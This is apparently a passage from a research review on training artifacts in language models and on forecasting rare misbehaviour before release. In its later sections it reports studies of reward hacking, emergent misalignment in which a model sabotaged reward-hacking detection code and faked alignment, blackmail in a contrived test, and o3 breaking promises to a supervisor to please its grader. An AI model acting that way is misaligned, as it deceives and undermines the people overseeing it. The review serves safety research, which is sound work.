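The search found the spacing bias partly by luck, and might never have tried spacing if one sampled response hadn't contained a typo. The typo led the language model to propose spelling errors as a feature. The reward model penalised spelling errors, and it penalised repeated words even more. The next variation was extra spacing, which it rewarded.

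To measure recall, Wang and colleagues added artificial preferences for three features to a reward model. Their search proposed the right feature most reliably when a moderate share of the sampled responses had it, and did poorly when nearly all or nearly none did. They conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive bias, but that there are probably more than ten biases in total.

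Other tools can also miss rare features. For example, *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for biases in only 50 preference pairs per reward model. It keeps a proposed bias only if the reward model disagreed with people on that pair and changing the feature in both directions affects the preference as predicted. A feature that decides one comparison in 50 has a 64% chance of appearing in the sample, but one that decides one in 1,000 has only a 5% chance.

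*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) breaks a reward signal down into a short, weighted list of plain-language objectives, without a preset list of candidates. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) trains a language model to write grading guides that reproduce a reward model's choices. A judge following these guides agreed about 76% of the time with a reward model based on ordinary users' preferences. One guide gave credit for concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and for accepting the user's premise, a mild form of sycophancy. This method is useful for finding broad tendencies, but including a preference for "goblin" that affected one comparison in 5,000 could raise agreement by at most 0.02 percentage points, so training would give the model almost no incentive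 to include it.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found long-known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found new biases involving the order of answers and the styles of particular models. A developer who trains with such a reward model could pass on the style of another company's model without using that model's responses as training examples.

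### Habits that come from fine-tuning examples

Supervised fine-tuning involves no reward, so auditors have to look for accidental patterns in the examples. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this for Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, has published its training data. Developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one thing, but a chunk can also teach a pattern that its creators never noticed.

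Tülu 3 sometimes answered with computer code when a question merely used formal language. To find the cause, Murray and colleagues had a language model write short descriptions of every prompt and response in the training data. They retrieved the 1,000 descriptions most similar to the answer's unexpected use of code and checked what the matching prompts had in common. Of these prompts, 831 used formal and elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those uses in one coding dataset.

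A very small part of the training data can cause an artifact. Tülu 3 sometimes output the false claim that Ai2 had made other companies' models. The source was 220 prompts about the model's own identity, out of 940,000 in its training data. An auditor who read 1,000 random prompts would have about a 21% chance of seeing any of the 220.

Murray and colleagues also tested causes by changing the training data. About 250 examples taught the model to correct false premises in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding examples with true premises. This is stronger causal evidence than OpenAI gives for the effect of creature words in its fine-tuning data.

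Later training doesn't necessarily remove such habits. One mathematics dataset contained many prompts in LaTeX and many answers that used a Python library, which Tülu 3 could not run. Adding LaTeX commands to ordinary mathematics questions made the model use the library 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it made up the results. This habit remained after reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though that training rewards correct answers.

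### From favoured features to learned habits

A list of favoured features overcounts artifacts if the model never learns some of them. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results, because a chat model may almost never write the text that a reward model favours. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a feature adds *d* to the reward regardless of the rest of the response, and *β* is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

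odds of the feature after training = odds before × exp(*d*/*β*)

With *d*/*β* = 3, the odds rise about twentyfold. A word that starts in one response in 10,000 would then appear in one in 500. Triple spacing that starts in one response in a billion would reach only one in 50 million. In practice its rate might not rise at all, because a model that writes ten million responses during training has only a 1% chance of producing triple spacing and receiving the higher score.

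The list also undercounts, because some artifacts come from combinations. OpenAI believes that its sycophantic GPT-4o update resulted from several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. As an invented example, suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point for flattery and a new one based on user feedback adds 1.5. If the new reward has a share *w* of the total weight, flattery increases the total reward only when 1.5*w* is greater than 1 − *w*, or when *w* is above 40%. Whether these two rewards train the model to flatter users can therefore depend on their weights.

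Testing the combined reward would reveal this problem. Interactions between datasets or training stages are harder to check. When Murray and colleagues removed the larger dataset that contained the 250 examples about inventions, the model became less inclined to contradict users in general, so the effect had not come from those examples alone. They also found that reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken habits from fine-tuning by amounts that are hard to predict. A developer who makes 20 changes has 190 pairs to consider, and retraining a large model for each pair would be very expensive.

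A developer could still use the list to estimate how many artifacts a reward produced. It would measure a random sample of the favoured features in the model before and after training, along with a comparison group of features that were equally common at the start but that the reward doesn't favour. If 30 of 100 favoured features became more common, and 10 of 100 in the comparison group did, the reward probably accounts for about 20 of the 30. Applying that rate of 20 in 100 to a list of 500 favoured features, the developer would estimate about 100 artifacts. Wang and colleagues didn't train a chat model to see which of their ten biases it would learn. Sodhi and colleagues likewise leave open whether removing an unwanted preference from a grading guide would change the model trained with it.

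### Oks's argument that strange habits are inevitable

In *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird*, the writer David Oks (2026) offers a more general reason to expect hidden artifacts. Drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, Oks compares training to the way societies pass on customs. People in ancient Mesoamerica learned to soak maize in water and ash, which prevented a deadly deficiency disease. They also blew on the maize before cooking it, which did nothing. Nobody could tell which step kept people healthy, so it made sense to copy them all.

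Oks argues that a model in the later stages of training is in the same position. The score doesn't show which features of a response earned it, so the model learns the incidental ones too, and training on its responses strengthens these habits in later models. Oks concludes that odd habits are "inevitable" whenever a capable system learns from sparse and coarse feedback.

The argument explains how a useless habit can accompany a useful one, but the comparison with maize is imperfect because a village has few chances to test each step separately, while a model in training can write many responses to the same task. In the coding experiment by Zhao and colleagues, for example, the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A feature unconnected with the score will appear in good and bad responses alike, so its apparent benefit tends towards zero over many comparisons. For a habit to grow steadily,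 the feature or something that regularly accompanies it usually has to increase the reward.

Artifacts can also arise without coarse feedback. Oks cites Tülu 3's response to "elucidate", but that habit came from supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model feedback on every token. Oks also misdescribes part of the goblin evidence. The essay says that goblins improved the score in 76 percent of "cases", but OpenAI reported 76 percent of datasets. The essay also attributes the high scores to human raters, whom OpenAI's account doesn't mention.

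Even if the argument is right, it barely helps estimate the number of artifacts. Suppose the number of artifacts in a model follows a Poisson distribution with mean *L*. The chance of at least one is then 1 − *e*^(−*L*), which is 95% when *L* is 3 and more than 99.99% when *L* is 10. Strange habits would therefore be practically inevitable whether the average was ten artifacts or ten thousand.

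## Forecasting how often a behaviour will occur after release

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it on a sample of conversations and look for unwanted behaviour. If none turns up, the size of the sample limits how common the behaviour can be. Suppose it occurs in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent conversations contain no case of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives, very nearly,

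*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million conversations without a sighting, a developer can be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than three conversations per million.

This assumes the developer would recognise every case. If its tools catch only one case in ten, the limit is ten times higher, at 30 per million.

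A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million, yet it would happen about 100 times a day in a service that handles a billion conversations a day. A model can have many such failures. If it had 1,000 different ones, the sample would include about 95 of them on average and miss the other 905. If the sample contained no failures of any kind, it would limit only their combined frequency, to about three per million at 95% confidence. That total could consist of 30 kinds of failure that each occur once in 10 million conversations, or 3,000 kinds that each occur once in a billion.

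### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The rule of three applies to ordinary use only if the sample resembles ordinary use, and prompts written by testers usually don't. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses real conversations instead. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the researchers add any it finds to their list. For each kind on the list, they settle the instructions that an AI grader will use to recognise it. The forecast rate for each kind is the share of replies that the grader flags. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations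 with the new model and compare the results.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concern dishonesty and similar faults, such as claiming to be working in the background. None concerns verbal tics, but OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that the method could measure any property of a model's responses. Counting creature words in simulated replies could have shown roughly how often a new model would mention goblins. OpenAI did use this kind of simulation to estimate rates of harmful content before releasing GPT-5.5.

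The simulation produces only one new reply per conversation, and the earlier replies come from the old model. It is therefore less able to detect artifacts that show only through repetition, such as ending every message with the same offer of help. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement, but they were looking for 20 categories that a grader can recognise in a single reply. They also left out business customers, conversations with file attachments and users who don't let OpenAI use their data, so the sample would miss an artifact confined to any of these.

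Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations and about 5.1% of those from simulated ones. Most of its mistakes about real conversations involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. Evaluation awareness should therefore distort these forecasts much less than it distorts ordinary audits. According to a reply in the forum thread *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models tend to mention being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, in real use as well as in simulation.

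Tools make realistic simulation harder. An agent's next step may depend on a website or a folder of code that has since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated ending mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

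### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with those from a set of challenging prompts that OpenAI already used in safety testing. The set consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the harmful-content categories. When the actual rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

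These percentages come from only 13 cases. The simulation predicted 12 of them correctly and the challenging prompts predicted seven. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven, a much smaller advantage.

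A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, recording it publicly before they saw the results, but the results didn't support it. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real counts. Although the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). The table shows rates for six of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

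| Behaviour | Old rate (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts it has indicated are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The average depends heavily on the most common behaviours. The simulation would have beaten the old rate on average without its poor forecast in the first row, and would have done far worse without its excellent one in the second. It was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Developers care most about large changes, but they can't tell before release which categories will change, so they don't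 know when to trust the simulation over the old rate.

Across three releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. To find the source of the larger errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. This ruled out changes in what users were asking, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was a mismatch between the simulation software and the software that runs ChatGPT, and they have since fixed the mismatch.

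The GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, but not all of them were made before the release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered the final set on 20 April, a day before they looked at the results.

Outside auditors can run a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons.

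### The calculator-hacking case

Only one new kind of misaligned behaviour is known to have appeared in ChatGPT during the four releases. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classifies it as reward hacking, so the likely cause is that training rewarded browser use whether or not the model looked anything up.

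When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated audit found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have caught it before any user saw it. Encouragingly, the audit found a behaviour that wasn't on the list. But calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues caution that finding one relatively common behaviour is only limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an audit that finds only 5% of new kinds of behaviour. The researchers also knew about calculator hacking before they ran the test. A new kind that escaped both the audit of the simulation and the audits of real conversations wouldn't count as a failure, because nobody would know about it.

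Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the old rate of 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real service, as one would expect for a behaviour that depends on a browser tool. An error this large could also hide a new behaviour. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, a simulation with 200,000 replies would have contained only three or four cases.

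### A limit on new kinds of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues also preregistered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's real ChatGPT traffic at a frequency of about 0.003% or more. Their audit of that traffic found no new kinds at all. Whether this supports the hypothesis depends on how they set the threshold.

They assumed that the audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 conversations, and that there were at most ten new kinds. They allowed a 5% chance that any kind above the threshold would appear fewer than ten times, or 0.5% for each of the ten. A kind has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times if it appears 20 times on average, so the threshold is

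20 / 700,000 = 0.00286%

or one conversation in 35,000. The rule of three would give a limit of about one in 233,000 for the same sample, but it assumes that an audit can recognise a new kind from a single case.

The threshold depends much more on the assumed recall than on the assumed number of kinds. Allowing for 100 new kinds instead of ten would raise the threshold only to 0.0034%, but it would rise to 0.029% if the audit recognised only one case in ten. Apart from the calculator-hacking test, there is little evidence about the audit's recall.

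Even if all the assumptions hold, a behaviour just below the threshold could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion conversations. The researchers assumed that there are at most ten new kinds, so the result doesn't show this. Because the audit covered only misaligned behaviour, a new verbal tic could have been far more common without contradicting the hypothesis.

OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Developers could run larger simulations, but measuring a behaviour that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many replies. For very rare behaviours, researchers have therefore developed methods that don't depend on seeing the behaviour at its natural rate.

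### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A model's replies vary, so a prompt that gets a safe answer on the first try may get a harmful one on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. They can measure this even when the behaviour never occurs in the test. For example, they can use a model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to write a particular harmful sentence.

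Some prompts have much higher elicitation probabilities than others, and a larger set of prompts is likely to include riskier ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. It roughly indicates how risky the worst of *n* prompts will be. The forecast assumes that

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are positive constants. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a nearly straight line once the score is high enough. They fit this line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it.

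Suppose that in a test with 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. Making the set of prompts ten times as large multiplies the exponent by three-quarters, from −8 to −6, and the formula predicts the same change for each further tenfold increase. The highest elicitation probability should then be about 10⁻⁴·⁵ among 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400, among 100,000.

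The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That share fell to 72% over a wider range of test sizes, including tests with only 100 prompts. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

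A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it can be enough to tell whether a dangerous answer is practically certain or very unlikely after release. However, the forecasts are based on ten prompts, so a different test set can produce a different forecast. They also assume that users will send the same sort of prompts as the testers. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only for sets of prompts up to about a thousand times as large as the test set.

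The worst prompt matters most when a single harmful answer could be disastrous. For a subtle artifact, such as a tendency towards cautious advice, the model's average behaviour across ordinary prompts is more relevant, and a sample of those prompts can measure it directly.

### Making a rare behaviour common, then correcting for it

Goodfire's amplification method makes rare behaviours easier to see but can't measure how common they are. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, solve this problem by correcting each response separately, a technique called importance sampling. They steer a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then collect *k* responses from the altered model to the same prompt. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is

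(1/*k*) × sum over harmful responses of (original model's probability of the response / altered model's probability of it)

If the altered model writes a certain harmful response with probability 1 in 100 and the original writes it with probability 1 in a million, the response counts as one ten-thousandth of a case. The method gives the right answer on average, as long as the altered model can produce every harmful response that the original can.

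In tests on small open models, the method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. With 500 responses, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The tests also showed that checking one answer per request can miss requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

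Small changes in wording had very large effects. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often the behaviour will occur in general use, where people phrase the same request in many ways.

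Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present RARETRAP, which needs only a model's responses. It divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. In one test, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write more than 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt:

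| Stage | Share of prompts that pass |
|---|---|
| Response of at least 878 tokens | 10% of all prompts |
| At least 1,719 tokens | 10% of those that passed the previous stage |
| At least 8,118 tokens | 10% of those that passed the previous stage |
| At least 20,000 tokens | 33.5% of those that passed the previous stage |

At each stage, RARETRAP makes small changes to the prompts that passed and keeps the new versions that also pass. Multiplying the four shares gives 0.0335%, or about one prompt in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 responses, and an ordinary sample of that size would have contained only one or two such cases. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

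But these probabilities don't show how often users will get extremely long responses, because the prompts don't resemble what people write. RARETRAP selects strings of 40 tokens at random with the help of a small language model, and using a different small model changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but are not estimates of how common a behaviour will be after release.

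### How to score an estimate of a rare event

Researchers also have to decide how to measure the error in an estimate of a rare event. If a behaviour occurs once in a million responses, an estimate of once in 100,000 and an estimate of zero are both off by less than 0.001 percentage points. On a logarithmic scale, the first estimate is off by a factor of ten and the second has infinite error.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, the penalty is

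∫ (*t* − *q*)(*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*) d*t*, from *t* = *q* to *t* = *p*

The small constant *ε* keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The constant *α* sets how large the penalty is for guessing too low, relative to guessing too high by the same factor. The two penalties are about equal at *α* = 1.5, and the penalty for guessing too low is larger at *α* = 2.

They used this score to compare ways of estimating how often a particular token would be a small model's most likely next token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The ranking depended on *α*. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their new method scored best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more, an older method scored best because it tends to overestimate.

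A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might prefer the older method, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger. But a consistent bias is a problem when estimating all of a model's unnoticed misbehaviour, because adding up many estimates that are all too high exaggerates the total.

### Behaviours that nobody has named

All these methods for rare events require researchers to decide in advance what they are looking for. Jones and colleagues need a specific behaviour to calculate an elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues need a judge that can recognise the harm. RARETRAP needs a measure of severity, such as length. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, divide such work into three stages, starting with defining the rare event. They study how often a small model trained on children's stories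 writes text that is very hard to read.

These methods estimate the frequency of behaviours that are already known or suspected. They could have helped someone at OpenAI estimate how often a new model would say "goblin", but only if that person already suspected it would. Even very accurate estimates for a hundred rare behaviours wouldn't show whether the model had another hundred or another ten thousand.

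Deployment simulation could also help estimate how many artifacts go unnoticed, because its audit is open-ended and its sample is random. An auditor could read a random sample of simulated replies instead of relying on user complaints, list every unexplained habit and count how many replies contain each one. From the numbers of habits seen in exactly one reply and in exactly two, the auditor could then calculate a lower bound on how many more a larger sample could reveal. Williams and colleagues searched only for misaligned behaviour and found one new kind in four releases, which is far too few for such an estimate.

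## What harmless artifacts imply about dispositions that matter for safety

Harmless habits such as the goblins matter for safety only because they make it likely that training has also given models unwanted habits that nobody has noticed, some of which may be dangerous.

The dangerous artifacts would mostly be dispositions, meaning tendencies to act a certain way in particular circumstances. For example, a model might lie to a supervisor when honesty would interfere with a task, or bypass a security control that blocks the task.

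There is good evidence for everything except the last step. If a model has *H* hidden kinds of artifact, and each independently has a chance *d* of being dangerous, then

probability of at least one dangerous kind = 1 − (1 − *d*)ᴴ

With 90 hidden kinds, the probability that at least one is dangerous is 60% if *d*, the proportion of kinds that are dangerous, is 1%, but only 0.9% if *d* is 0.01%. Verbal habits are evidence about *H*, the number of hidden kinds, but they provide very little evidence about *d*, even if every noticed habit is harmless. If people have noticed 30 kinds and none is dangerous, *d* could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, which would mean eight or nine dangerous kinds among the 90. This assumes hidden kinds are no more likely to be dangerous than noticed ones.

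Some artifacts in the real record were not harmless, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy and GPT-5.1's calculator hacking. To say more about *d*, we need to know whether the processes that produce odd habits also produce dispositions that matter for safety.

### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that merely accompanies what the reward favours, and the mathematics is the same whether the trait is a favourite word or a tendency to deceive. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived how the average level of a trait changes in one training step. Let *s* be a response's score for the trait, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let *ω* be the response's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Then

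change in the average of *s* = covariance of *ω* and *s*

For example, suppose 1% of responses have a trait, and a step makes those responses 10% more likely on average. The covariance is 0.1 percentage points, so the trait rises to 1.1%. After 25 such steps, it would reach about 11%.

The formula is a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. Soubki and colleagues compare the process to a Soviet experiment that bred foxes only for tameness but also produced floppy ears and spotted coats.

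They tested the equation on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether its own answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right during training, then tested the model with wrong suggestions. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training if the model had trained with no suggestions or with ones that were right 10% or 25% of the time. Of the nine models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time, five ended up following almost every wrong suggestion.

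The other four had the same reward and equally reliable suggestions, and differed from the five only in their random seeds. A developer could therefore run the same training twice and get the disposition only once, which limits how much they can learn about the next model from one model's record. The equation can't predict such an outcome either. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes between two saved versions of a model once both exist.

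Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and others at Apollo developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety group Redwood Research. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

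Suppose a developer has enough computing for 10,000 training updates, split evenly across tasks. With ten tasks, a trick that works on only one of them can be reinforced by 1,000 updates. With 1,000 tasks, it can be reinforced by only ten. A strategy that works on every task can be reinforced by all 10,000 either way. More variety could therefore leave a model with fewer narrow quirks and stronger general dispositions, in which case a fall in the number of quirks would not be reassuring.

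### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study from November 2025, provides some of the best evidence that a model that learns a narrow habit can pick up worse ones with it. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with malicious users and fake agreement with its developers' aims, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

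Safety training on ordinary chat made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely eliminated the broader misbehaviour, although the model still learned to cheat.

That remedy suggests that the spread depends on whether training presents the habit as wrongdoing. Mentioning a goblin breaks no rule, so the study gives little reason to expect sabotage from a model that does it. It is much better evidence that one bad habit can lead to others. MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the information about cheating, so their results don't show how often ordinary training would start the process.

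### Traits copied from a teacher model

Models can also pick up dispositions by imitating examples that look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model with a trait generate data unrelated to that trait, then trained a "student" model on the data. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the teacher's instructions include "You are obsessed with cats", and it continues sequences of numbers. The sequences never mention cats, yet the student sometimes becomes obsessed with them too. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could spread the same way. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions nearly 10% of the time.

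The later paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's parameters have less reason to worry. But some of the most reliable demonstrations used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide evidence from training closer to what developers do. They examined a version of Google's Gemini that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. Unlike other models, it expressed negative emotion, got confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The date confusion and the blackmail both came largely from the teacher model that wrote the training examples.

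These two traits disappeared when another model's answers replaced the teacher's on some small sets of prompts, but not when those prompts and answers were deleted. The remaining examples apparently still transmitted the traits, though Engels and Nanda couldn't identify which examples, or which features of them, were responsible.

Date confusion and negative emotion both passed from teacher to student models, which is unusually direct evidence that a harmless oddity and an alarming behaviour can reach a model by the same route. A developer who notices date confusion knows that the model is picking up its teacher's traits, and has a reason to check for worse ones. But the evidence covers only these two traits, and the negative emotion depended less on the teacher than the date confusion did.

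### Models that side with the grader

A model trained with extensive reinforcement learning might learn to do whatever it expects to score well, even when its developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same whenever the grader, the automated process that scores responses, rewards what the developers want.

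The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. For the other, they described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that values finishing the task. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

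| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break the promise, and multiplied the odds for the late version by about 68. Before this fine-tuning, the late version broke the promise about as often as the copy in the 87% condition.

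Højmark and colleagues found the same trend for choices with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over the run. The method also correctly identified the favoured authority in models the researchers had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a separate test, training an open model from OpenAI to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. This fits Anthropic's finding that cheating spreads.

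OpenAI released none of these o3 versions, and the effect may not occur in other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Both results can be right, because the amount and kind of training vary widely between models. Together they suggest that reinforcement learning can produce this disposition but doesn't always do so.

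### Reasons to expect fewer dangerous dispositions

Verbal habits and goals may arise in different ways. To acquire a verbal habit, a model only has to make a word slightly more likely, but to seek reward in Højmark and colleagues' sense, it has to represent its grader and use beliefs about the grader to guide its actions, often over many steps. Such behaviour may be very rare at the start, leaving training little to select. In 25 training steps, one trait rose from 1% of responses to 11%. The same growth would take a trait that started at one in a million responses to only about one in 92,000.

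Researchers also know much less about how goals generalise than about how word counts change. They lack a principled way to predict an agent's behaviour in new settings from its training history. To address this, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. If researchers can't predict which goals a known training history will produce, they can't infer much about a model's goals from a verbal habit.

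Developers also search harder for dangerous artifacts than for harmless ones such as odd words. Suppose training creates 1,000 kinds of artifact, ten of them dangerous, and developers find and remove 80% of the dangerous kinds but only 10% of the harmless ones. Two dangerous kinds and 891 harmless ones remain, so the dangerous share of the remaining kinds is about 0.2%, down from 1%. Applying the original 1% to the remaining 893 kinds would give an estimate of about nine dangerous kinds instead of two.

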